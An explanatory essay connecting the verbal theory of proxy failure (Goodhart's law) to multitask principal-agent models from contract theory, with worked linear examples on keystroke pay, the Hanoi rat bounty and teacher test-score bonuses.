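# Principal-agent and multitask incentive theory as a formal theory of proxy failure

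## Proxy failure and what a formal theory of it would have to do

Proxy failure is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to the goal it stands for once someone rewards it or selects on it. A school system whose *goal* is educated children cannot observe education directly, so it uses test scores as a *proxy*. If it then ties money or careers to the scores, teachers may find ways to raise them that teach the children little, and the scores become a worse guide to education. People in many fields have noticed this pattern and given it many names. The best known is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about British universities.

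A recent verbal theory of proxy failure covers governments, markets, animals and brains. Its proponents do not know what a formal version would look like, but economists may already have written one for at least some of these cases. Since about 1990, contract theory, a branch of economics, has had mathematical models of people who work towards an imperfect performance measure.

### The theory of John and colleagues

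The verbal theory comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with twenty commentaries and a reply. The four researchers come from neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology. They begin with a colonial bounty on rats in Hanoi that led residents to breed rats, then describe about two dozen other cases, from the body counts of the Vietnam War to peacock tails, and argue that a single mechanism underlies all of them.

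John and colleagues use four terms. A *regulator* is anything that pursues a goal by giving feedback to something else. The *goal* is the state of affairs that the regulator tries to bring about, or behaves as if it were trying to bring about. An *agent* is whatever receives the feedback, and the *proxy* is the output or property of the agent that the regulator bases its feedback on. The terms are deliberately broad. A regulator may be a government, a market, a peahen choosing a mate or a circuit in the brain, and an agent may be a teacher, a peacock or a pattern of neural activity. Neither has to be conscious. A peahen presumably does not think about the fitness of her chicks, but biologists can explain her choices well by supposing that she pursues it. The only requirement for an agent is that it have more than one way of producing the proxy.

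The theory then comes down to three propositions:

- A regulator with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Feedback on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- Proxy and goal do diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure.

The case for the first proposition is that regulators have to choose between options, though they cannot observe most goals (nobody can run a continuous census of rats) or foresee every consequence of what they reward. Anyone who chooses consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, is in effect scoring the options on a single scale. A regulator that consults ten indicators therefore still ends up with one number if its choices are consistent. This helps a formal theory because mathematicians know how to maximise a single number, which is partly why John and colleagues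 rejected proposals to extend the word "proxy" to rules of thumb and spoken requests. Some commentators objected that real regulators need not be consistent. For example, a body that tracks thirst and hunger separately may have no overall score for food and drink. John and colleagues accepted the point and agreed that several conflicting proxies can slow proxy failure.

The pressure in the second proposition arises when feedback on the proxy has consequences for the agents and many causal paths lead to the proxy but bypass the goal. Higher stakes make the pressure stronger. In the teaching example, a lesson that makes children curious may serve education without ever showing up in a score. Drilling past papers raises the score and does little else. Ordinary teaching of the syllabus serves education somewhat and also raises the score somewhat. The school system rewards scores to get more ordinary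 teaching, but teachers shift towards drilling, possibly at the expense of the lessons that made children curious.

John and colleagues add that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort, and that a more complicated system is more likely to contain such actions. They say the second claim still needs a rigorous test. One commentator, Moldoveanu, attributed proxy failure to agents who understand the task better than the regulator does. John and colleagues replied that agents need no sophistication, because if they vary at random and the regulator keeps the high scorers, a low-effort way to score high will eventually turn up.

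The third proposition has to explain why so many proxies hold up reasonably well, and it is the weakest of the three. John and colleagues list many constraints. A firm whose sales targets ruin its profits may go bankrupt, so competition limits how far the targets can stray. Some biological signals are impossible to fake because they have a direct causal tie to the quality they advertise. A proxy can also inflate for everybody and still carry information. But the proposition gives no way to measure the pressure or the constraint before the outcome is known. The constraint's strength is inferred from whether the proxy survived, so it is hard to see what observation could count against the claim. A formal theory would have to predict, from quantities measurable beforehand, how far proxy and goal diverge and in which cases they stay together.

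### Open and closed failure

Several commentators gave examples of measures that had been bad from the start, rather than measures that had become bad. In their reply, John and colleagues therefore distinguished *open* from *closed* proxy failure. In open failure, the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone pursuing it. In closed failure, the proxy gets worse because agents pursue it or because the regulator selects on it. Their original definition covered only closed failure.

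The two cases can call for opposite practical advice. Relying more on a proxy that is merely poor may still bring the goal closer, while relying more on one that agents are already exploiting tends to make things worse. For instance, the commentator Konrad Szocik argued that the share of women and minorities in positions of power is a failed proxy for equality, since quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues answered that a measure's failure to help where nobody applies it is open failure, and if anything a reason to apply it more widely. They allowed that quotas could also cause closed failure, through a backlash or a false sense of success.

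Whether a failure is open or closed depends on the choice of goal. If the goal is to understand a psychological trait, a test of that trait that nobody has properly validated is an open failure. If the goal is for psychologists to communicate sound concepts to each other, and competition for journal space favours simple scores over well-validated ones, the same test is a closed failure. To tell the two apart, a formal theory needs to compare how well the proxy tracks the goal under reward with a baseline of how well it does so when no reward depends on it.

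### Contract theory in plain words

Contract theory studies how one party, the *principal*, should reward another, the *agent*, when the principal cannot see what the agent does. The standard example is an employer and an employee. This problem is called *moral hazard*. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as arising when an action is costly to take and others observe it only imperfectly. Economists distinguish it from *adverse selection*, where what is hidden is a trait the agent had before the two parties began dealing, such as talent or honesty.

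The order of events is always much the same, and *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) gives it in a standard form. The principal announces a reward rule. The agent weighs the reward against the cost of effort and chooses the action that is best for itself. The action yields a benefit to the principal that depends partly on chance. The principal's payoff is the expected benefit minus the expected payment, so a sensible principal works out what the agent would do under each possible rule before choosing one.

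A small example shows the kind of result this produces. Two partners share their revenue equally. Each unit of effort adds 1 to revenue, and an effort of *e* costs the person who makes it *e*²/2. The partners would do best together at *e* = 1, the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. But each of them keeps only half of what an extra unit brings in, weighs the cost against 1/2, and stops at *e* = 1/2. Their joint surplus is then 3/4 when it could have been 1. In general, an agent *i* with a share α*ᵢ* of the output *Y* works up to the point where

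α*ᵢ* · ∂*Y*/∂*eᵢ* = *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*),

that is, where the agent's own slice of the extra output equals the extra cost. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that as long as effort stays hidden and the partners divide exactly what they earn, no way of dividing it will in general restore the best outcome.

That is a shortfall of effort, and revenue is still a sound measure. Proxy failure requires an agent with more than one task, as in *multitask models*. In *Multitask principal–agent analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom let the agent divide attention among several tasks. Rewarding one task draws attention away from the others, so the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for performance. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his career as a move from models narrowly about pay for performance to broader models of this kind.

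They have since become standard. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) calls them the "workhorse" for settings where agents can affect the observed outcome in several ways, and its own version has an agent who chooses between productive effort and "window dressing". This looks very much like the second condition of John and colleagues, because window dressing is a path to the proxy that bypasses the goal.

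### Whether economists have already done the job

John and colleagues write that management and economics may have studied proxy failure more intensely than any other discipline, though under different names. They credit economic theorists with a range of equilibrium models that describe it. The recurring result, they report, is that a principal should reward a measure less strongly when agents can distort it. Yet they end the article by calling the existing formal models "highly domain specific" and saying it is unclear how a formal model of their unified mechanism might look.

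In their reply to the commentators, John and colleagues return to the question of why nobody had connected principal-agent theory, signalling theory in ecology and research on AI alignment. Each has a literature that seems to address proxy failure, so the connection should have been noticed if proxy failure is one phenomenon. They admit that the similarities may be superficial, but they lean towards the explanation that scholars find it hard to read each other across disciplines. Their own team needed more than three years of almost weekly meetings to be confident that its members were talking about the same things. This explanation is believable, but it leaves open whether the economists' mathematics would carry over to the other fields. John and colleagues offer little argument that it would not, apart from a doubt about models that describe systems at rest. Oliver Braganza, the article's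 last author, told an interviewer for the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the next step would be to see whether the disciplines' mathematical models can be unified too.

Economists have their own terms for proxy failure. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* calls it the multitasking problem, or the "you get what you pay for" problem. The Chicago economist Derek Neal explained Holmström's work in Education Next in 2016 in terms of *alignment*. A metric is well aligned with true performance if the actions that raise it also raise true performance in proportion. When a metric is badly aligned, agents waste effort on raising it. Neal never mentions Goodhart, but he is describing proxy failure.

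He does disagree with the slogan about where the damage lies. Suppose that a high-stakes test leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test preparation that builds few lasting skills. Since all schools lose the same three weeks, their scores still track the differences in achievement between them, and the test remains a good measure. For Neal, the damage is the lost three weeks, and its size depends on what the teachers would otherwise have done with them. It is large in a school with strong professional norms and small in one where little good teaching goes on anyway. A formal theory therefore has to distinguish the information left in the proxy from the loss to the goal, which John and colleagues tend to conflate when they discuss "divergence".

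Not everyone would accept that multitask theory formalises Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) says that the law had no formal statement until a few attempts in recent years, which implies that the 1991 models do not count as one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a statistical version, in which whether pushing the measure ever higher is useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on how often very large gaps between the two occur. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that Goodhart was talking about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers use them for control, and regards the gaming of targets as a wider and more complicated problem. If Davies is right, the multitask models are a theory of gaming, not of Goodhart's law. The disagreement is partly about naming,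 since the concept of proxy failure covers both.

### Five questions for any case

Results in contract theory depend on assumptions that are doubtful in many of the systems to which John and colleagues apply the idea of proxy failure. Five questions make these assumptions explicit.

1. *Does someone choose the reward rule to serve the goal?* A principal designs the rule and, in the standard models, can commit to it in advance. No peahen designed her taste for long tails. Where there is no designer, the results about the best rule lose their point, although the results about how agents respond to a given rule may survive.

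2. *Does the agent weigh reward against cost?* An employee does, more or less. Under selection the agent may do nothing at all except persist or disappear. Selection might still arrive at the outcome that a calculating agent would have chosen, but somebody has to show this for the case at hand.

3. *Is the set of possible actions known and fixed?* The economist who builds a multitask model writes down the tasks at the start. John and colleagues expect agents to keep searching, and to find actions that the regulator never thought of. A model can say nothing about the cost or the appeal of an action that is missing from its list.

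4. *Does behaviour settle into an equilibrium?* An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do. Most predictions in contract theory describe such a state, so they apply only if the system gets there and stays for a while.

5. *Whose loss counts as failure?* In contract theory the answer is usually the principal's. John and colleagues hold that failure always depends on who or what one has named as regulator, goal and agent, and the peacock's tail shows how much can turn on this. If the peahen's goal is to have sons whom other peahens will find attractive, as the commentator Nonacs proposed, a long tail serves it perfectly well. If her goal is a healthy mate, the tail may mislead her. And if the standard is the average fitness of the population, peafowl on a neighbouring island who never developed the taste would, other things being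 equal, be better off, because they would waste less energy on display.

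## Typists paid by the keystroke: the basic model of distorted effort

According to one story, the welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and one typist began tapping a single key repeatedly during lunch. The company wanted typed documents, but it used the number of keystrokes as a proxy, and a useless keystroke raised that number as much as one that helped produce a document.

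The evidence for the story is thin. Fortune's *Mr. Lincoln's formula* (1944) describes the company's pay system in detail, and even explains how the head of the order department saved the clerks from copying each order several times, but it doesn't mention pay by the keystroke. That omission is only weak evidence against the story, because a 1944 article could have missed a short experiment or come too early for it. By Fortune's account, the company had used piece rates since 1914 and could change a rate only by distinctly changing the job. At least one American employer also paid typists by the piece in the late 1960s, though per thousand labels, not per key. The story is best treated as an anecdote, but it is simple enough to put into equations.

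### The model step by step

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie published the standard linear model of distorted effort in 1994. The Harvard economist George Baker had published a related model in 1992, and in 2002 he gave a version close to the one below. Budde, who traces this literature to Feltham and Xie, says linear models are popular because they have exact solutions in situations where the usual principal-agent model yields hardly any.

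Suppose the typist has two tasks, useful typing and useless tapping, and puts effort *a*₁ into the typing and *a*₂ into the tapping. Together the two numbers form a vector *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). A second vector, *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂), lists how much a unit of each kind of effort contributes to the employer's goal, and a third, *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂), lists how much it contributes to the proxy. Then

goal = *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

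proxy = *g*·*a* + noise

where the noise is pure chance, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A jammed counter would be an example. The employer cannot see *a*, so pay can depend only on the proxy:

pay = *s* + *b* × proxy

Here *s* is a base salary and *b* is the incentive strength, the extra pay per unit of the proxy. Effort costs the typist |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2. Each additional unit of effort on a task is therefore more tiring than the last, and effort on one task does not make the other harder or easier.

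The typist also dislikes uncertain pay. In the standard treatment, as Holmström and Milgrom put it, a pay system both allocates risk and rewards productive work, and the two functions conflict when the agent is risk-averse. The model captures this by subtracting *rb*²σ²/2 from the value of the pay, where *r* measures how strongly the typist dislikes risk. The typist then chooses *a* to make

*s* + *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

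as large as possible. One more unit of useful typing brings in *bg*₁ and costs *a*₁, so the typist stops where *a*₁ = *bg*₁. The same reasoning gives *a*₂ = *bg*₂. In vector form,

*a* = *b* *g*.

The goal vector *f* does not appear in this result. The typist's mix of tasks depends only on how much each task adds to the keystroke count, and a larger *b* increases effort on all of them in the same proportion. Corts (2007) makes the same point about workers who must both sell and look after customers. An employer who measures only sales cannot shift the balance between the two tasks.

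The employer, anticipating all this, sets *s* so that the typist is just willing to take the job. The pay must then cover the typist's effort and the unpleasantness of the risk (counting the typist's next-best job as worth zero), and the employer keeps

net value = *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²(|*g*|² + *r*σ²)/2.

Raising *b* a little adds *f*·*g* to this and takes away *b*(|*g*|² + *r*σ²). The best incentive strength is where the two are equal:

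*b*\* = *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²).

### A worked example

Let *f* = (3, 0) and *g* = (3, 4). Useful typing is worth 3 per unit and adds 3 to the count. Tapping is worth nothing but adds 4 to the count, because a typist can go faster without having to think about words. These values give *f*·*g* = 9 and |*g*|² = 25. If we ignore risk for now, the net value is 9*b* − 12.5*b*², which is highest at *b* = 9/25 = 0.36.

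| Incentive strength *b* | Useful typing | Tapping | Value to the goal | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.72 | 2.16 | 2.88 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12.5 | −3.5 |

If the measure were perfect, with *g* equal to *f*, the employer could set *b* = 1. The typist would then do 3 units of useful typing and no tapping, for a net value of 4.5. With the keystroke counter, the employer can get at most 1.62, and setting *b* above 0.72 is worse than paying no bonus.

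Useful typing rises in proportion to *b*, and at *b* = 1 it equals what a perfect measure would have produced. An employer who looked only at finished letters would think the scheme a success. The loss comes from the tapping, which tires the typist and which the employer pays for, either directly or through a higher base salary. At *b* = 1 the tapping accounts for 8 of the 12.5 units of cost.

These figures assume that the employer can lower the base salary to offset the bonus. At *b* = 0.36 the typist earns a bonus of 3.24 for effort that costs the typist 1.62, so the base salary has to be 1.62 below what the typist could get elsewhere. If the employer guarantees every typist the going wage and adds the bonus on top, its profit is 9*b* − 25*b*². The best *b* then halves to 0.18, and the employer keeps 0.81.

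### Distortion is an angle, and noise is something else

The distortion of a proxy is the angle θ between *f* and *g*, which one can calculate from

cos θ = *f*·*g* / (|*f*| |*g*|).

When the two vectors point the same way, θ is zero and cos θ is 1. In the example, cos θ = 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6, so θ is about 53 degrees. Without risk, the most the employer can get is |*f*|²/2 × cos²θ, where |*f*|²/2 is the net value under a perfect measure and cos²θ is the share of it that remains under the distorted one. In the example, this is 4.5 × 0.36 = 1.62. This maximum doesn't depend on the length of *g*, because an employer who counted keystrokes in hundreds would pay a hundred times as much per unit.

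Noise introduces a second factor, |*g*|²/(|*g*|² + *r*σ²). Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* similarly splits the costs of hidden effort into a part that depends on noise and a part that depends on "congruity", Feltham and Xie's name for a good fit between *f* and *g*. If *r*σ² is 11 in the typing example, the best *b* drops from 0.36 to 9/36 = 0.25, and the net value falls to 1.125.

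Noise and distortion both call for a weaker incentive, but they cause losses in different ways. Suppose an employer counts only useful keystrokes, so that *g* = *f* = (3, 0), but the counter is unreliable, with *r*σ² = 16. The net value is 9*b* − 12.5*b*², the same as for the distorted but reliable counter at every value of *b*, so someone who saw only the employer's accounts could not tell which counter the firm was using. But the typist with the unreliable counter never taps a useless key, and the loss comes from the risk in the pay. Averaging the unreliable counter over many independent weeks shrinks the noise, and the net value climbs towards 4.5, whereas averaging does nothing to reduce distortion.

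The angle also depends on the costs of effort, as Budde shows by extending the congruity index to more general cost functions. If the effort cost of tapping were only a quarter that of the same amount of useful typing, the best *b* would fall to 9/73, about 0.12, and the net value to 0.55. Keeping the original cost formula but measuring tapping in units as tiring as those of useful typing gives the same answer, and changes *g* to (3, 8). Working out the distortion therefore requires knowing how easy each activity is for the agent, as well as knowing the proxy and the goal.

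The formula for *b*\* has predicted employers' behaviour poorly. Researchers usually test it by checking whether incentive pay is lower where outcomes are more uncertain. Canice Prendergast surveyed studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) and mostly did not find the expected pattern. Some studies found the opposite. Baker conceded in 2000 that the ability of agency theory to predict the pattern of incentives in organisations "has not been very impressive". These results count against the principal's half of the model, particularly the term for risk. The equation for how agents respond to a given *b*, *a* = *bg*, could be roughly right even if few employers have ever chosen the best *b*.

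### The rat bounty in Hanoi

In the typing example, a bonus is worth paying as long as it is small, but in colonial Hanoi it seems that no bounty was small enough to be worth paying. John and colleagues take this history from Michael Vann. In the spring of 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague began to pay rat catchers for every dead rat. When the piles of corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered the whole population one cent per tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps released to breed. Others farmed rats. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than before.

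Suppose residents can hunt wild rats or breed them. Let *f* = (2, −1) and *g* = (1, 3), so that a unit of hunting improves the rat problem by 2 and yields one tail, while a unit of breeding makes the problem worse by 1 and yields three tails. Then *f*·*g* = 2 − 3 = −1, so the two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. Without risk, the net value of a bounty *b* is −*b* − 5*b*², which is negative for every bounty above zero. At *b* = 1, the residents hand in ten tails and the rat problem gets worse by 1. The formula for *b*\* gives a small negative bounty, which is a tax on tails, but a tax would help only if residents could do a negative amount of breeding, so the best bounty is zero.

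John and colleagues note that their general causal diagram would need an extra arrow for Hanoi, because breeding rats directly harms the goal as well as diverting resources from it. In the linear model, the minus sign in *f* represents this arrow.

These numbers are invented with a century of hindsight, but the officials could have tried to find out the sign of *f*·*g* in advance. At *b* = 0, the net value changes with *b* at a rate of exactly *f*·*g*, so a small bounty in one district, with a count of live rats before and after, would have shown whether the first few cents helped. Such a trial needs only two rough counts rather than a continuous rat census, though it would have to run long enough for the farms to open.

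### Adding a second measure

Suppose Lincoln Electric's imaginary keystroke counter had a companion that counted only useless keystrokes, with *g*₂ = (0, 1). If the employer pays 1 for each unit of the original count and deducts 4 for each unit of the new one, the typist responds to the weighted sum

1 × (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0).

This is exactly *f*. The typist does 3 units of useful typing and no tapping, and without risk the net value is the full 4.5. The second counter measures nothing the employer wants, but it is useful because it isolates what was wrong with the original.

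In general, the agent's effort under several measures is *b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + …. If the measures are free of noise and some weighted sum of them equals *f*, the principal can eliminate the distortion. With two tasks, any two measures that reward the tasks in different proportions are enough. Ten tasks may require ten measures, though fewer are enough if some weighted sum of them equals *f*.

In Hanoi, the equivalent would have been a fine for breeding rats. With a bounty of 2 per tail and a fine of 6 per unit of breeding, residents do 2 units of hunting and no breeding, for a net value of 2. To impose the fine, officials would have had to find the farms.

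Noise makes large corrections expensive, because a weight of −4 multiplies the variance of the second counter by 16. If *r*σ² is 1 for that counter and zero for the original one, the full correction costs 8 in risk and leaves the employer with a net value of −3.5. The best weights are then about 0.53 and −1.06. The typist still does some tapping under these weights, and the net value is 2.38, better than the 1.62 from the original counter alone but well short of the 4.5 possible without noise. A principal who does not know the right weights can instead keep the weights it uses secret. An agent who dislikes risk and cannot tell which task will pay more has a reason to work on both, though the secrecy adds to the risk.

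The real Lincoln Electric also used several measures. Workers received a yearly bonus on top of their piecework earnings, and in each of the three years before Fortune's article the bonuses were larger than the salaries. James Lincoln, the president, set each worker's bonus himself, without a precise formula. He considered piecework earnings first, but also length of service and "general usefulness to the company". A typist who tapped one key all through lunch would presumably have been rated poorly on usefulness. The piece rates also applied to products whose output was easy to define. The direct labour needed for one type of welding machine fell from 112 hours in 1921 to under 20 by 1944. According to the article, the pay system should not get all the credit for the company's success, since sales were growing fast and larger volume usually cuts costs anyway.

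John and colleagues argue that a consistent regulator ends up with a single number, and they list this among the reasons why proxies are imperfect. In the linear model, the two counters do collapse into a single score, (3, 0), but this score has no distortion, although each counter on its own was badly distorted. Adding an indicator can therefore remove distortion even when the regulator ends up with one number. Collapsing the indicators is harmless in itself, and the damage depends on the angle between the combined score and the true objective.

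Their conclusion can still be right because, as they also argue, regulators cannot observe or foresee everything. Suppose the typist discovers a third activity, padding letters with pleasantries. It adds 2 to the original count and does nothing for the employer, and the second counter misses it because the words are real. The combined measure changes from (3, 0) to (3, 0, 2). With the old weights, the net value drops from 4.5 to 2.5. Reducing the incentive to 9/13 of its former strength brings the net value up to about 3.1, and raising it further would require a third counter.

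### Which claims about proxy failure the model supports

The pressure towards divergence that John and colleagues describe can be proved in the linear model. Whenever *b* is above zero and *f* and *g* point in different directions, the agent puts effort into the wrong mix of tasks. Higher stakes also increase this pressure. Tapping grows in proportion to *b* and its cost grows with *b*², while the benefit of useful typing grows only in proportion to *b*. A strong enough incentive on a distorted measure therefore always does more harm than good.

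The basic model gives less support to the popular wording of Goodhart's law. Each keystroke unit comes with 9/25 = 0.36 units of value whatever the incentive, so the proxy gets no worse as *b* rises. The proxy deteriorates only if the agent would have done something better without the reward. Suppose the typist would do one unit of useful typing out of professional pride, and that only effort beyond this is costly. With no bonus, value and keystrokes are both 3, a ratio of 1. The ratio is 0.52 at *b* = 0.36 and 0.43 at *b* = 1, and it keeps falling towards 0.36. This makes the distinction between open and closed failure precise, since the ratio without a reward is the baseline and the drop from it is the closed part. These ratios don't show whether the counter can still be used to distinguish good typists from bad ones. The model also leaves out effort substitution, in which a reward for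 one task draws effort away from another, because it treats the costs of the tasks as separate.

The model supports a weaker version of what John and colleagues suggest about complexity. Additional tasks keep making a proxy worse only if they keep weakening its link to the goal. With a single task that helps both goal and proxy, there can be no distortion, and with two or more, an exact match between *f* and *g* would be a coincidence. If *f* and *g* point in random directions among *n* tasks, cos²θ averages 1/*n*, so a random proxy becomes nearly worthless in a complex system. But people don't usually pick proxies at random. If every task helps both goal and proxy by some random amount between 0 and 1, cos²θ settles near 0.56 as the number of tasks grows.

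The model clearly improves on their third proposition, about what holds the pressure in check. Given *f*, *g*, the costs of effort and the noise, it predicts how much useless effort a given bonus will cause and what the bonus will cost. It explains less about why a regulator would choose a sensible *b*. A firm might learn to keep *b* below 0.72 to avoid bankruptcy, but a ministry could leave it at 1 for decades.

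All of this assumes that the principal knows *f* and *g*, and that the list of tasks is complete. James Lincoln doubted the second assumption, at least where workers were trying to slow a job down. He told Fortune that an expert worker knows "10,000 ways" to do so that the boss cannot detect. Omitting even one action can turn an expected gain into a loss. An official in Hanoi who knew about hunting rats but had never thought of breeding them would work with *f* = 2 and *g* = 1, set the bounty at 2, and expect a net value of 2. Residents who could also breed rats would respond with 2 units of hunting and 6 of breeding. The official would receive 20 tails instead of the expected 2, the rat problem would be worse by 2, and the net value would be −22.

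## Teachers and factory workers: effort that leaves the unmeasured task

In the keystroke model, a bonus never makes the typist do less useful typing, because effort on one task does not make the other harder. The model therefore leaves out effort substitution, which can occur in teaching. A teacher who spends an evening marking practice tests cannot spend it planning a science project, so a bonus for test scores may deprive pupils of something they would otherwise have had.

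Holmström and Milgrom introduced their 1991 model with a dispute over teacher pay in the United States. Supporters of bonuses for test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well, and argued that a fixed wage would be better. The model shows when the opponents are right. It also offers an answer to the old puzzle of why so many employers pay a flat wage even where they could measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus.

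### Tasks that compete for the same hours

Holmström and Milgrom assume that how tiring the agent finds the work depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. An hour is equally tiring on any task, and it makes the next hour more tiring, even on a different task. They also assume that the agent enjoys working, up to a point.

Suppose that a teacher has some time each week outside the fixed timetable and can use it for test preparation or for other teaching. If *t* is the total number of hours, the cost of effort is

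(*t* − 10)²/2.

This is zero at ten hours. With fewer hours the teacher gets bored, and with more the teacher gets tired. The value to the pupils is √(*t*₁*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the hours spent on the two tasks, so the pupils gain nothing if the teacher drops either task.

On a fixed wage, the teacher works ten hours and does not mind which task they go to. The head can ask for five hours of each, which is the best way to split ten, and the value is 5. If the school pays a test-score bonus worth 2 per hour of test preparation, the teacher adds hours until one more would cost 2, which happens at *t* = 12. Other teaching earns no bonus, so test preparation gets all 12 hours and the value falls to zero. If the school could also pay 2 per hour for other teaching, the teacher would again have no preference between the tasks. The head could then ask for six hours of each, and the value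 would be 6.

| Pay | Test preparation (hours) | Other teaching (hours) | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bonus of 2 on test preparation | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bonus of 2 on both tasks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Bonus of 0.5 on both tasks | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0.125 | 5.125 |

The bonus of 2 on both tasks produces the most value, but it is too high. An extra hour, split evenly, adds only 0.5 to the value, and each of the last hours costs the teacher more than that. The best bonus on both tasks is 0.5 per hour, and even this improves on the fixed wage by just 0.125.

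The one-sided bonus raises test preparation from 5 hours to 12, so it would seem a great success to someone who looked only at that task. A much smaller bonus would do the same damage. At 0.02 per hour, the teacher would work 10.02 hours, all of them on test preparation, because the teacher spends every hour on the better-paid task, however small the difference in pay. In the typing example, by contrast, a small enough bonus was always worth paying.

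### When a fixed wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom prove their result for a builder who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Under the conditions of the proof, the best linear contract includes no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

The proof is short. Without a bonus, the builder works only the hours they don't mind working and is willing to divide them as the homeowner wishes, so both tasks get some attention. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes the builder attend only to finishing on time. The renovation is then worthless to the homeowner, despite the builder's extra effort. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because the builder then stops trying to finish on time.

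This reasoning holds only if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. The builder must also be willing to do some work without a bonus, and able to move an hour from one task to the other with no extra effort.

A bonus can be the better choice if the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential. Suppose an hour of other teaching is worth 4 and an hour of test preparation is worth 2, whatever else the teacher does, and the teacher willingly works *h* hours. On a fixed wage, the head asks only for other teaching, and the value is 4*h*. A bonus of 2 per hour of test preparation leads the teacher to do *h* + 2 hours of it, worth 2*h* + 4, at an effort cost of 2. The net value is then 2*h* + 2, which is more than 4*h* if *h* is below 1. For a teacher who willingly works ten hours, the bonus would reduce the net value from 40 to 22. Bonuses therefore make more sense for people who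 would otherwise do very little.

The result is also less stark if the teacher dislikes doing too much of one thing. In the example of the pupils who need both tasks, this dislike can be modelled by adding *d*²/8 to the cost of effort, where *d* is the difference between the hours on the two tasks. A bonus of 2 on test preparation then leads to 7.5 hours of it and 3.5 hours of other teaching, and the value rises slightly, to 5.12. A bonus of 4 leads to 10 and 2 hours and a value of 4.47, and a bonus of 6 leads to 12.5 hours and half an hour and a value of 2.5. After subtracting the cost of effort, the best bonus is about 0.17, and it improves on the fixed wage by only 0.02.

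For cases like this, Holmström and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the agent does not mind risk, it comes down to

*b*\* = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of one more hour on the rewarded task and *B*₂ the value of one more hour on the unrewarded task. The number *s* is how many hours the agent withdraws from the unrewarded task for each hour that the bonus adds to the rewarded one. In the example with the extra cost, *s* is 0.6. If *s* × *B*₂ is larger than *B*₁, the best bonus is negative, so the school should penalise high test scores even though the tested skills are worth something. A school could in principle estimate *s* in a small trial before introducing a bonus everywhere, which makes it the kind of quantity a predictive theory of proxy failure needs.

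### Intrinsic motivation

Holmström and Milgrom say explicitly that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only beyond it. The ten willing hours in the example are this *intrinsic motivation*, the willingness to do a job for its own sake, and the case for the fixed wage depends on them. Holmström and Milgrom also explain that earlier models could ignore such hours because, with a single task, the work an agent would do anyway makes no difference to the best contract. With several tasks, a bonus can pull those hours away from where they do the most good. Some commentators hold that economists leave out intrinsic motivation. This is a fair description of the keystroke model, in which a typist without a bonus does nothing unless one adds professional pride as a separate assumption, but it is wrong about Holmström and Milgrom.

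Their version of intrinsic motivation is narrow, though. It fixes the number of hours a teacher will work willingly, and it assumes that a teacher on a fixed wage has no favourite task. Psychologists have suggested that paying people for an activity can also make them less willing to do it, an effect known as crowding out. A head who sees only that nobody runs the science club any more might not know whether the cause is crowding out or effort substitution. But total effort rises under substitution, from 10 hours to 12 in the example, whereas it can fall under crowding out. Substitution should also reverse as soon as the bonus ends, while lost enthusiasm might not come back.

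### Equal pay per hour, separate jobs and house rules

An agent who can freely move hours between two tasks will work on both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. Equal pay per hour may require different bonuses per test point. If an hour of arithmetic raises scores by 4 points and an hour of spelling raises them by 2, the bonus per point must be twice as large for spelling. If the school cannot measure one of the tasks at all, an hour on that task earns nothing, so an hour on any other task should earn nothing either.

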